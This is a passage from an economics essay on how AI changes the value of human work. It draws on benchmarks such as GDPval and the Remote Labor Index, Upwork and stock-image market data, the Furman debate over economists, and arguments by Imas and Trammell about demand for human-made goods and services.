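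The model also shows why some workers lose their jobs gradually and others all at once. Firms where people and AI work together replace people gradually as AI improves. But when people work in human-only firms, small improvements in AI may at first eliminate no jobs. In one simulation, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until AI-only production becomes slightly cheaper than theirs, and then all of them lose their jobs. These simulations are not forecasts. According to the paper, present AI systems coordinate poorly, which in the model helps explain why impressive test scores have so far had little effect on total employment.

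### Demand, checking and minimum wages

Growing demand can make up for the work lost to automation, as it did for a time in weaving, but this doesn't happen with every product. As Patel pointed out, people who have had enough to eat don't buy much more food just because it is cheap, and farming now employs a far smaller share of workers.

Extra demand helps the translator only if buyers still have a use for her work. Suppose cheap translation leads shops to order ten times as many words. If every page still needs an editor, and editing a machine's draft takes a tenth of the time that translating from scratch did, the hours of human work stay the same. If the machine's version is just as good without an editor, machines will do all the translation, and her hour will still be worth −$3. Extra demand could then raise the value of her hour only by making machines more expensive, for instance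 if computing power ran short.

Machine errors support human pay by creating work for checkers and raising the replacement cost. The machine's cost of 1 cent a word might consist of 0.1 cents for computing and 0.9 cents for an editor who costs $18 an hour and reads 2,000 words in that time. If errors became so rare that buyers stopped checking, the editor would have no work and the replacement cost would fall to 0.1 cents. A translator whose version is worth 3 cents a word more than the machine's could then earn at most $7.50, down from $12.

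Some kinds of work still need a lot of checking. Wang and colleagues report that AI help improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained high, at roughly 26% to 36%. Checking creates work only for people who can catch the errors. In the rheumatology trial, students received wrong advice in 29 cases and ended up with a wrong diagnosis in 8 of them because they accepted it.

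A minimum wage can price a person out of a job while her work still has value, as in Ana's case. If the law requires $15 an hour, an employer can hire the translator without a loss only if buyers value her version at 4.6 cents a word or more, instead of 1.6 cents. At 4 cents, her work is worth $12 an hour, and she could go freelance, since minimum-wage laws generally apply only to employees. But she would have to find her own clients, wait unpaid between jobs and correct her own mistakes, so she might still clear no more than $12 an hour.

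## Routine work: how AI output compares and what has happened to pay

Routine work here means work whose buyer can specify the result in advance and check it afterwards, and doesn't much mind who produced it. Answering customers' questions, tidying data, translating product pages, writing standard code and drafting short analyses mostly fit. Economists often use the word more narrowly, for work that follows fixed rules. A two-page note on the latest inflation figures can count as routine here because a reader can tell whether the numbers are right and the note is clear, even though no set of rules produces a good one.

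A buyer might pay extra for a person's work because it is better or because a person did it, but only the first reason applies to routine work. The premium g in the formula for the value of an hour, h(c + g) − k, therefore shrinks as the machine improves, and it reaches zero once the machine's output is as good as a person's. Employment overhead can make the work worthless even while people are still slightly better at it.

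### Tests against paid professionals

OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly computer-based occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned work they had done into 1,320 tasks, each consisting of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. The average task took an expert seven hours.

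For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the human and AI versions without being told which was which. Two experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Models most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions.

On those figures, an employer who had to choose either the AI's work or the person's every time would have slightly preferred the person's. A win rate also counts a slightly worse report and a disastrous one as the same loss, so the employer would have to check the AI's work. GDPval's graders took over an hour for each comparison, about a seventh of the time an expert took to do the average task. Even so, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that experts could save time and money by trying an OpenAI model first, reviewing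 its output, and doing the task themselves if the output wasn't good enough.

Models have improved a good deal since then, though the newer scores are harder to interpret. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on a version of the test called GDPval-AA v2, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. These are Elo scores, the type of rating used for chess players, and on the usual scale a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. The scores rank models against each other and don't measure how often either model would match a professional.

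*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gave AI much lower scores. The researchers bought past projects from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and kept 240 of them, including 3D models, floor plans, animations, data analysis and web apps. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $633. An AI agent received the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

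In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. The most common reasons for failure were amateurish quality (46% of failures) and incomplete work (36%). The successes were mostly sound editing, logos, report writing and finding data.

By July 2026 the top score was 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Newer models have probably passed these scores. Some of the gain comes from a better setup. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise the work before it was handed in.

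Under those conditions, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If its successes were spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects, replacing the freelancer on 15.8% of projects would save about $100 in freelancer fees per project attempted. A client who tried Fable 5 first on every project, and hired a freelancer whenever it failed, could spend more than that on the attempts. But the $150 is a cap, and many runs presumably cost less. A client would also do much better by using AI only for the kinds of work it usually gets right.

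Checking the AI's work would add to the cost. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have missed this. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, the judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, almost three times the human evaluators' rate.

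### Why the two tests disagree

The top AI scores on two tests published in the same month were 47.6% and 2.5%. Project length does not seem to explain the gap. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index was no lower on projects that took people longer, and models took minutes to do some work that takes a person hours, such as digital art or coding.

The kind of work explains more. GDPval consists largely of office documents, which the first models tested on it were good at producing. A typical Remote Labor Index project requires someone to operate specialised software and deliver several files that fit together. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that GDPval measures how much AI could help with tasks many professions share, such as writing and web searches, while their own Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can finish a project alone.

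Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* also contrasts GDPval's detailed task descriptions with the looser briefs that freelancers get from real clients. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when given less context, and they note that working out what the task is can take real effort. Someone has to do that work before a machine can do the rest, so the cost of replacing a worker with a machine should include it.

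GDPval is a better guide to routine work than the Remote Labor Index, because its tasks have specified results, while many Remote Labor Index projects are creative. But in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks in both tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession. Neither test covers customer support well, because the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing directly with clients and GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people.

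### Prices and numbers of jobs on freelance platforms

Freelance platforms are a good place to look for effects on pay because clients buy one piece of work at a time and can stop whenever they like. A freelancer can lose income because each job pays less or because there are fewer jobs. Average prices can hide a drop in the number of jobs. If clients stop buying the cheapest translations but keep buying expensive ones, the average price rises even though many translators have no work.

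Translators seem to have lost income mainly because they got fewer jobs. *AI and Jobs* (2023) examined a matched sample of 2,276 freelancers and compared translators with construction designers, whose field ChatGPT was unlikely to affect. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, translators' jobs fell by 9.0% relative to the designers'. Clients also filled fewer translation jobs overall. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that translators' earnings fell without a significant change in price.

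The same review describes a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou that compared Upwork freelancers in occupations exposed to ChatGPT with those in less affected ones. After ChatGPT's release, writers in the exposed occupations had 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, which implies about 3% less per job. These losses are small, but they date from the first months after the release, when the technology was much weaker.

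AI is likely to take small jobs before large ones, because overhead makes up a larger share of a small job's cost. Suppose a client needs a product description, and finding a freelancer, explaining the job and reading the result would take $20 worth of the client's time. If ChatGPT can produce an adequate description in a minute or two, the client is better off using it even if the freelancer works for nothing. On a $3,000 project, the same overhead would add less than 1% to the cost.

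More recent evidence suggests that clients also care less about which freelancer they hire. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, measured how well a freelancer's profile and price predicted whether clients would hire them. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), the data covered 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. The researchers compared job categories where language models can do much of the work, such as translation and writing, with categories such as photography, before and after ChatGPT's release.

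In the categories exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7%. Workers' profiles, including education, work history and client ratings, became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, and price became slightly more useful. Cheaper workers won about 3.2% more contracts than expected from the earlier trend, and this gap reached 7.9% between mid-2025 and early 2026.

One explanation is that clients now see less difference between a good freelancer and a cheap one, perhaps because both use AI. Another is that freelancers use ChatGPT to polish their profiles, which makes the profiles less informative. Polishing can't be the full explanation, because client ratings and work history, which are harder to embellish, lost about as much predictive power as freelancers' self-descriptions. Either way, experienced workers earn less for their extra skill than they used to.

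AI can also push down prices for work it hasn't done. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh. One of them, Israt, asked a client why the offer was so low, and the client answered, "I can do this with AI, too." A client's threat to leave can lower the price even if the client is wrong about what AI can do. Another freelancer said his community once refused to design a logo for under $5, but people now did it for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template websites and AI. Only three of the people interviewed directly described pressure on prices, so the interviews illustrate how it happens but can't establish how common it is.

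Outside the freelance platforms, translators' work has changed as well as shrunk. Many now correct machine drafts, a task called *post-editing*. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that clients often treat the machine's draft as nearly complete and see the translator's job as fixing it. Clients then pay for the translator's improvements, and a better draft leaves less to improve. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes agencies imposing poorly paid post-editing jobs on translators, and reports claims of a shortage of skilled subtitlers as people leave the trade. It also describes a continuing need for excellent translators at the top of the market and a growing range of technical jobs for linguists.

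### Twenty economists or an AI system

Salaried work is harder to price than freelance work because the employer buys a mixture of tasks. Furman told Neil Irwin of Axios that, given a choice between 20 staff who had or were pursuing doctorates and today's AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems." He later estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what the Council of Economic Advisers did under him. The council produces a lot of routine work, meaning notes and briefings that a senior economist can check.

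In his November 2026 account, Furman applies the idea to his own career. As a junior staffer under President Clinton, he tracked economic data, wrote short memos and helped draft speeches. He believes AI could now do 95% of that job under the direction of senior economists. The other 5% included finding a new tie for his boss, Joseph Stiglitz.

As chair of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, Furman mostly attended meetings, briefed the president, testified to Congress and persuaded people. He thinks AI can't do those things, and says the reason isn't that he was cleverer as chair than as a beginner there. For the same reason, he expects junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, to be safer than many senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers, who mostly write on a computer and email the result.

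Many of Furman's former colleagues disagreed. Irwin (2026) collected their objections in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said the work was highly tailored. People in the White House want to know how a jobs report bears on the president's trip that day, and he thinks AI is bad at reading a room. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, noted that Furman's staff went on to jobs such as running economic policy at the Treasury, and wrote that "no model does that."

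Sahm also argued in a Bloomberg column, described in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *用AI换掉20个经济学家”，奥巴马前顾问引爆论战* (2026), that Furman put the council's tasks ahead of its mission. She thinks the most important part of that mission is to stop bad ideas. The economist Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever wrote was a memo opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs, which he wrote while on the council's staff in the 1960s. In Sahm's experience, staff economists on loan from universities are more willing to say no than political appointees, and AI often fails to point out bad ideas.

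Furman says the council would still need people for meetings, the press and Congress, but far fewer of them. Those who stayed would talk constantly with economists inside and outside the government, partly so that somebody would challenge their ideas. He thinks complaints that AI makes up facts are mostly out of date, and to test this he built a program that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours. He distinguishes whether AI could replace the staff from whether it should, and claims only that his view is "not so obviously wrong."

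Much of the disagreement is about whether a junior economist's work is routine. If the president needs a correct summary of the unemployment figures by six o'clock, a reader can check it, and a person who writes it no better than AI adds nothing. Sahm argues that the same person occasionally notices that the question itself is wrong, which nobody asked for or could have specified. It is hard to set a salary for something so valuable and rare. Both sides argue from experience, because nobody has compared the advice the council gives when it employs junior economists with the advice it gives when it uses AI instead.

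### Which routine work has shrunk and which has grown

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, has the most recent Upwork data on which work clients are buying less of. It compares each category's share of job postings in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The 2025 shares in the first column below are the 2026 shares minus the reported changes.

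| Kind of work | Share of postings, early 2025 | Share of postings, early 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 0.66% | 0.37% | −44% |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Data analysis and testing | 1.07% | 0.78% | −27% |
| Data entry and transcription | 1.39% | 1.09% | −22% |
| Customer service and technical support | 1.12% | 1.23% | +10% |

These are shares of a shrinking total. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that Upwork postings fell by 19.1% overall in the first half of 2026, and postings for beginners by 29.3%. If the overall figure is right, customer service postings fell by about 11% even though their share grew.

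Chin and colleagues also found that people use ChatGPT heavily for content writing, which makes up about 14% of the conversations they sampled. Clients may be using ChatGPT to draft blog posts and product descriptions that they would once have paid someone to write. Of 63 categories, 43 fit this pattern, losing share if they were relatively common in ChatGPT use and gaining share if they were relatively uncommon, but the other 20 did the opposite. The comparison can't show that AI caused the changes, and both companies have a commercial interest in the subject.

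Short, simple writing, translation and data jobs are the most likely to have become worthless. Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was noticeably affecting contracts of $500 or less, according to 虎嗅网. A client who can get an adequate result from ChatGPT has no reason to hire someone for such a job at any price. Other clients still post these jobs, so the work still has a market price, but there is less of it and more of it goes to workers who charge less. Most routine freelance work has therefore lost some of its value, and the part that has become worthless is hard to count because nobody posts those jobs.

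Translation is splitting in a similar way. Work correcting machine drafts is still available but pays little, while expert translation is still in demand. Translation postings fell by 20% in 2025 and writing postings by 32%, according to figures from the data firm Vollna quoted by 虎嗅网. Neither figure has a comparison group, and postings fell in 11 of the 12 categories Vollna tracked that year, so AI may account for only part of either drop.

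Some of the work that has grown consists of fixing AI's mistakes. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) cites a Guardian report that listings for cleaning up AI output had risen by 87%, though freelancers complained that clients offered too little pay. One Bangladeshi freelancer said that clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI and then get stuck. This leaves him with a smaller but harder job than before.

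Work that uses AI has grown faster, with mixed results for pay. According to 虎嗅网, Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average pay per contract fell by 13%. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects of the same type posted in the same month. But MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, and that freelancers on hourly AI-related contracts worked about 41% more hours. The bigger budgets may mostly pay for more work.

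When analysis becomes cheaper, an organisation can also want more of it. Casey Mulligan, who served on the council under President Trump, said at the Furman debate that after he built AI tools at two federal offices, the offices needed more economists because demand for their research had grown. This is one manager's account of two offices, but it illustrates what happens when an employer has many unanswered questions and still needs people to answer them.

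Growth of this kind can reverse as AI improves. After ChatGPT's release, web developers on one platform completed more jobs and earned more, while translators lost work. *AI and Jobs* explains the difference by an inflection point, before which AI helps the people in an occupation and after which it is good enough at their work to displace them. Between early 2025 and early 2026, web development's share of Upwork's postings fell by about two percentage points, more than any other category's. Mobile development's share rose by slightly more than that, so clients may have been asking for different products, and programmers who could switch may not have lost anything.

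## Creative work and the demand for human makers

In routine work, the premium g in the formula h(c + g) − k disappears once a machine's version is as good as a person's. Human-made paintings, novels and songs could stay valuable even then, because buyers may pay extra for work made by a person. Suppose a reader thinks an AI's story is $2 better than a writer's but would pay $3 extra for a human author. Then g is $1, and the reader would pay that much more for the writer's story. If the reader can't tell which story is which, the $3 is lost and g is −$2.

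### Quality when the maker is hidden

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared the quality of human and AI prose. They paid 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini worked from the same instructions and sample passages. Readers then chose the better written of two excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work, and 516 college graduates represented the general public.

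The researchers then repeated the test with versions of ChatGPT that they had *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on the complete works of one author each. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt. The percentages in the first column are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Readers | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
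| College graduates | 57% | 70% |

Trained writers strongly preferred human prose until the AI was fine-tuned on the author's books. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of the change to a sharp drop in clichés after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers would have charged $25,000. The $81 excludes the work of turning raw text into a publishable book, which could be most of the cost. The test also used short excerpts, so it did not show whether an AI could sustain a plot for 300 pages, though the models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old.

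The college graduates barely agreed with one another about which excerpts were better. So even when readers prefer AI on average, many like the human version more, and a writer who could find them might still make a living. In a much larger blind quiz by The New York Times, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

People have similar trouble with pictures. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a human had made. Half of the 11,123 participants got 60% or fewer right, when guessing would have given 50%, and the two pictures they most often named as their favourite were both by AI. The participants all came from one blog's readership and enthusiasts had submitted the AI pictures, so the test is weak evidence about the average viewer or the average AI picture. *Beauty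 Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which reanalysed the answers, also describes a survey of 3,002 people in three countries, most of whom were guessing when they tried to tell human-made images, audio and text from machine-made ones.

Tests that involve imitating a famous author or picking a favourite from a set of pictures don't show whether people have better ideas than AI. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *Creative destruction*. They asked 296 amateurs and 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, to improve simple computer games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. The agent did the programming, so the participants contributed their taste. For comparison, a language model sent the same agent a single message of instructions. The participants could play their game and revise it over three rounds, but the language model could not.

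Other players then offered real money to play the new versions for at least a minute instead of the originals. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. The professionals did better than the amateurs but trailed the AI by 0.16 standard deviations. Players also rated the AI's games as more creative. Conlon and Schwardmann looked among the top games for a few by humans that were better than any of the AI's and did not find them, even though the human games came from hundreds of different people and the AI's came from one model using the same prompt.

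The professional designers lost to the AI, although before seeing its work they had predicted that their own games would earn 17 cents more than the AI's. They changed their minds after reading the AI's idea, before playing its game. A creative worker who relies on having better taste than a machine may therefore be slow to notice when that stops being true.

### What people pay when they know

Early experiments on labelling work as human-made or AI-made found a bias towards human makers. In 2023 research described by MIT Sloan, people who knew the source of some content favoured the human version but did not particularly dislike the AI version. Participants in a study described by Columbia Business School conceded that AI art was as skilful as human art, but judged it less creative and worth less money. Chen and colleagues cite similar findings for music and poetry. Raj, Berg and Seamans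 (2026) found that disclosing the use of AI in creative work produced a persistent bias against that work.

People can rate AI work lower without giving anything up. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story, labelled as written by either a human or an AI. People who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it and offered as much money and effort to read the rest.

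The game experiment supports the same conclusion. Conlon and Schwardmann told some players who had designed each game. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents when players didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did, and the 0.8-cent difference could easily be due to chance. Players who saw the labels remembered them correctly for 93% of games, so they had noticed them. Telling them that the human designer would receive their money made no difference either.

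This is good evidence that people are not generally willing to pay more for human work, but the experiment gave human makers little chance to earn a premium. The label described a human designer as someone who had worked with an AI, so no game was wholly a person's work. The designers were unnamed and had no reputation, and the games were software that anyone could copy.

People paid more for a person's work in an experiment that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel. Participants bid real money for a physical art print. Some were told that a person had made it and others that an AI had, and some were told that it was the only copy and others that there were 500. Imas told Patel that people valued the single human-made print much more highly than the single AI-made one. Imas writes in *What will be scarce?* that being the only copy added 44% to the value of the human-made print and 21% to the value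 of the AI-made one. He put the result more strongly to Patel, saying that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI-made print.

Imas's explanation is that people see anything an AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist. The idea builds on Imas and Madarász's *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion* (2020), which argues that people value a thing more when others want it and can't have it. In one of the paper's experiments, people were willing to pay about twice as much for the same product after learning that some others, chosen at random, would not be allowed to buy it. The participants were anonymous, so they were not trying to impress anyone.

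If buyers pay for rarity, only some makers can profit from it. Suppose a print sells for $100 when there are 500 copies and $144 when there is one. An artist who would sell only one copy anyway gains $44 by promising not to make more. An artist who could sell all 500 would give up $50,000 to earn $144. Human-made work may therefore keep its premium most reliably in objects and performances that are hard to copy, and less reliably in books, songs and games, which are mostly sold as copies.

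### Labels and undisclosed AI use

Buyers can pay extra for human-made work only if they believe a person made it. Chen and colleagues found that people tend to assume this about work they like. Respondents to the picture test judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The tendency was about as strong when the favourite was made by AI. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and many of them believed a person had made it.

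The data can't show whether people believe a human made a picture because they like it, or like it because they believe a human made it. Either way, the effect on sellers is similar when pictures aren't labelled, because good AI work can earn whatever extra people would pay for human work.

If buyers can't tell human work from AI work, human makers could lose part of their premium even though buyers still value human work more. Suppose buyers will pay $30 for a drawing by a person and $10 for one by an AI. If half the drawings on sale are by AI, a buyer who can't tell which are which and doesn't mind the risk will pay $20 for any of them. If nine in ten are by AI, she will pay $12. The person's drawing then sells for $18 less than it would if buyers knew who made it.

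For this reason, Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, argues that if audiences value human work, credible proof of origin becomes economically important. Software can't reliably provide that proof. In the prose experiment, the detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the ordinary AI excerpts but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Authors sometimes reveal their use of AI by accident. One fantasy novelist published a book that still contained a request for the AI to imitate another writer.

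Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that courts could make prominent disclosure a condition of using copyrighted books to train AI. But they did not test whether disclosure would change readers' choices, and they warn that readers might choose the AI book anyway if it were much cheaper.

### An image marketplace that admitted AI

A large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license, offers a test of labels outside the laboratory. In December 2022 it began letting artists sell AI-generated images if they labelled them. It kept AI out of some categories, mainly because of legal concerns about brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares the categories that opened to AI with those that stayed closed, before and after the change. This method assumes that both groups would have developed in the same way without the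 change.

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives more recent estimates:

| Measure | Change after AI entered |
|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% |
| Active artists | +47% |
| Images produced without AI | −15% |
| Active artists not using AI | −29% |
| Total sales | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −28% |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that a category with 100 sales before the change would have 182 afterwards, 72 of images made without AI and 110 of AI images. Of the 110 AI sales, 82 would be additional and 28 would replace sales by artists who didn't use AI. The images were labeled when buyers made these choices.

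The marketplace charges the same price for every image and pays the artist a third of the net price, so artists lost income through fewer sales, not lower prices. Sales of images made without AI fell by about the same proportion as the number of artists making them. The average artist who stayed therefore sold roughly as much as the average artist had before, and the loss seems to have fallen largely on those who left.

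Goldberg suggests that the artists who left were the weaker ones, because the quality of the remaining non-AI images rose slightly. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) quotes him as saying "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave." He infers this from the images, whose quality the researchers measured by predicting how well each would sell. An artist whose work sold badly may have been less skilled, or may have specialised in the kind of picture that AI makes well.

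Subject matter also affected which artists stayed. In Goldberg and Lam's earlier results, artists who didn't use AI left in larger numbers from categories without people in the pictures. A seller needs a legal release from anyone whose likeness appears, which is harder to arrange for an AI-generated face. Production in the smallest categories shifted almost entirely to AI. In the newer analysis, AI images cluster around similar content, and artists who don't use AI have moved towards more distinctive images.

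Buyers of stock images mostly want something to illustrate an article or a pamphlet, so making those images is closer to routine work than making art for a gallery. Fans of Japanese-style drawing presumably care more about the artist. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a large site where artists post such work, and followed the majority who did not adopt AI as their main tool. After a prominent image generator came out, illustrators posted significantly less and their work drew less attention from viewers. The declines were steepest for those who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon. Comic artists were less affected, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the need to keep a consistent style across panels. Image generators have since improved, so this protection may not last.

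### Why a few makers can prosper while others earn nothing

A translator has time for only so many clients, so when the best one is busy, clients hire the next best. A novelist can supply every reader in the world, because each extra copy of a finished book costs almost nothing. Readers have little reason to settle for their second choice, so a few authors earn most of the money. Readers' time limits sales, and every new book competes for it.

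Suppose readers of one kind of novel buy 200,000 e-books a year. Ten famous authors sell 10,000 copies each, and 990 lesser-known authors share the remaining 100,000, or about 100 each. At $3 a copy, a lesser-known author earns about $300. She spends $200 on a cover and proofreading, which leaves about $100 for her work.

Then 9,000 AI-written novels come out, just as good as hers, and readers buy no more books than before. The 100,000 sales are now spread over almost 10,000 books, so hers sells about ten copies and brings in $30. She loses $170 by publishing it. Her writing has become worthless in the strict sense, although the price of a novel hasn't changed and her book is no worse. The famous authors still earn $30,000 each. If readers tire of sorting through unknown names and shift half of those 100,000 purchases to the famous ten, each will sell 15,000 copies and earn $45,000.

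The outcome depends on whether readers buy more when there is more to choose from, as buyers of stock images did. Attention seems harder to expand. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher named Zhang estimated that AI coding agents had raised the number of new smartphone apps by about 160% by April 2026 compared with two years earlier. Meanwhile, the number of apps with more than ten reviews fell significantly.

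Thirteen authors sued Meta for copying their books to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted that a flood of AI books could harm authors in the same way, by diluting their market. He expected well-known writers such as Agatha Christie to lose little, but thought the harm might fall on newcomers and keep the next Agatha Christie from selling enough to continue writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues are less sure that fame protects writers, because the readers in their study preferred AI imitations of famous styles. But those readers didn't see any names, and an author's name is a large part of why fans buy a book.

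An artist's name can also sell work made with AI. Christie's, the auction house, held its first AI art sale in early 2025. Artists criticised it, partly because AI companies had trained their models on other people's work. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) reports that the sale raised $728,784, of which $277,200, or 38%, came from one work by the well-known artist Refik Anadol. The evidence that unknown makers lose sales is much stronger than the evidence that famous ones gain them.

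### Could demand for human makers support labour in general?

Imas thinks demand for human involvement could keep a large part of the workforce employed even if machines could make every product. He uses *relational work* to mean work that buyers pay for partly because a person does it, and he includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and waiters as well as artists. These sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

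Imas's argument relies on what people buy as they get richer. As food became cheap, the share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% now, and spending moved to other things. He cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services cheap, people will in effect be richer. Imas expects them to spend a larger share of their money on things whose value depends on a person's involvement, as rich households already do with restaurants, entertainment and education. He also thinks this demand is hard to satisfy fully, because people want what others can't have.

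Imas cites Starbucks as one example. The company automated more of its coffee-making, then decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas per shop. A few years of one company's staffing decisions can't settle how much customers would pay for human service if a robot were much cheaper. Imas acknowledges that nobody has the data to say which jobs are relational, and he wants researchers to measure what people would pay to keep a human in each kind of work. He limits the claim to rich countries and predicts only that the labour share won't fall to zero, not that it will hold steady.

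Trammell's essay for Forethought sets out a simple version of this optimistic case and then a reply to it. In his model, a person's satisfaction is

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services, and N stands for the range of machine-made goods that exist. With N fixed, more and more of the same goods bring less and less extra satisfaction. People can have a hundred yurts and not want another. L stays at 1, because the number of people doesn't grow with the number of machines. Prices follow from how much people value one more unit of each, and these give the share of spending that goes to human services:

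| Machine-made goods (K) | Share spent on human services, N fixed at 10 | Share spent on human services, N rising in step with K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

In the middle column, people have all the machine-made goods they want and spend nearly all their income on human services. In the last column, inventors keep creating new machine-made goods that people want, and the share spent on human services shrinks. Trammell expects something closer to the last column. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 reasoning that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on singers. People today are far richer, but they spend almost nothing on singers, mostly because they can buy newer inventions such as cars and smartphones.

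The two economists disagree about how well the spending of today's rich predicts future spending. Imas points out that billionaires spend heavily on handmade clothes, original art and attention from other people. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell replied that this shows only how people spend a larger budget on the goods that exist now. By his argument, a medieval lord's spending on servants and musicians would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money today. Imas responds that handmade goods lost out when most people were too poor to refuse a cheaper machine-made version, and that this could reverse once basic goods cost very little. Trammell admits that either outcome is possible.

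Even in the last column of the table, an hour of a singer's time buys the same quantity of machine-made goods as before, from a wider range, so the singer's work has not become worthless. Patel also raised the worry that money flows out of the human economy and may not return, because a barista spends part of her pay on machine-made goods but the machines don't buy coffee.

Trammell's argument about time does imply that human services could become worthless. Enjoying a performance takes an evening that could be spent on something else. Suppose a viewer values an evening at a play at $30 and an evening at home with free AI entertainment at $50. Even with a free ticket, she would stay home unless the theatre paid her at least $20, so the actors' work is worth nothing to her. Trammell expects machine-made experiences to keep improving, which means people would give up more by spending their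 time on anything else. His argument is weaker when the purpose of the evening is to be with other people, such as at a dinner with friends, though people rarely pay for that.

Chess is the best evidence that people will pay to watch other people do what machines do better. An IBM computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on a phone now plays better than any human. Professionals still earn money from chess, and Trammell acknowledges that people spend more in total to watch humans play than to watch programs. Anyone with a phone can get the strongest moves for free, but spectators pay to see whether a player like Magnus Carlsen can find them under pressure. Tournament organisers therefore have to stop players from secretly consulting a program, the chess equivalent of undisclosed AI use.

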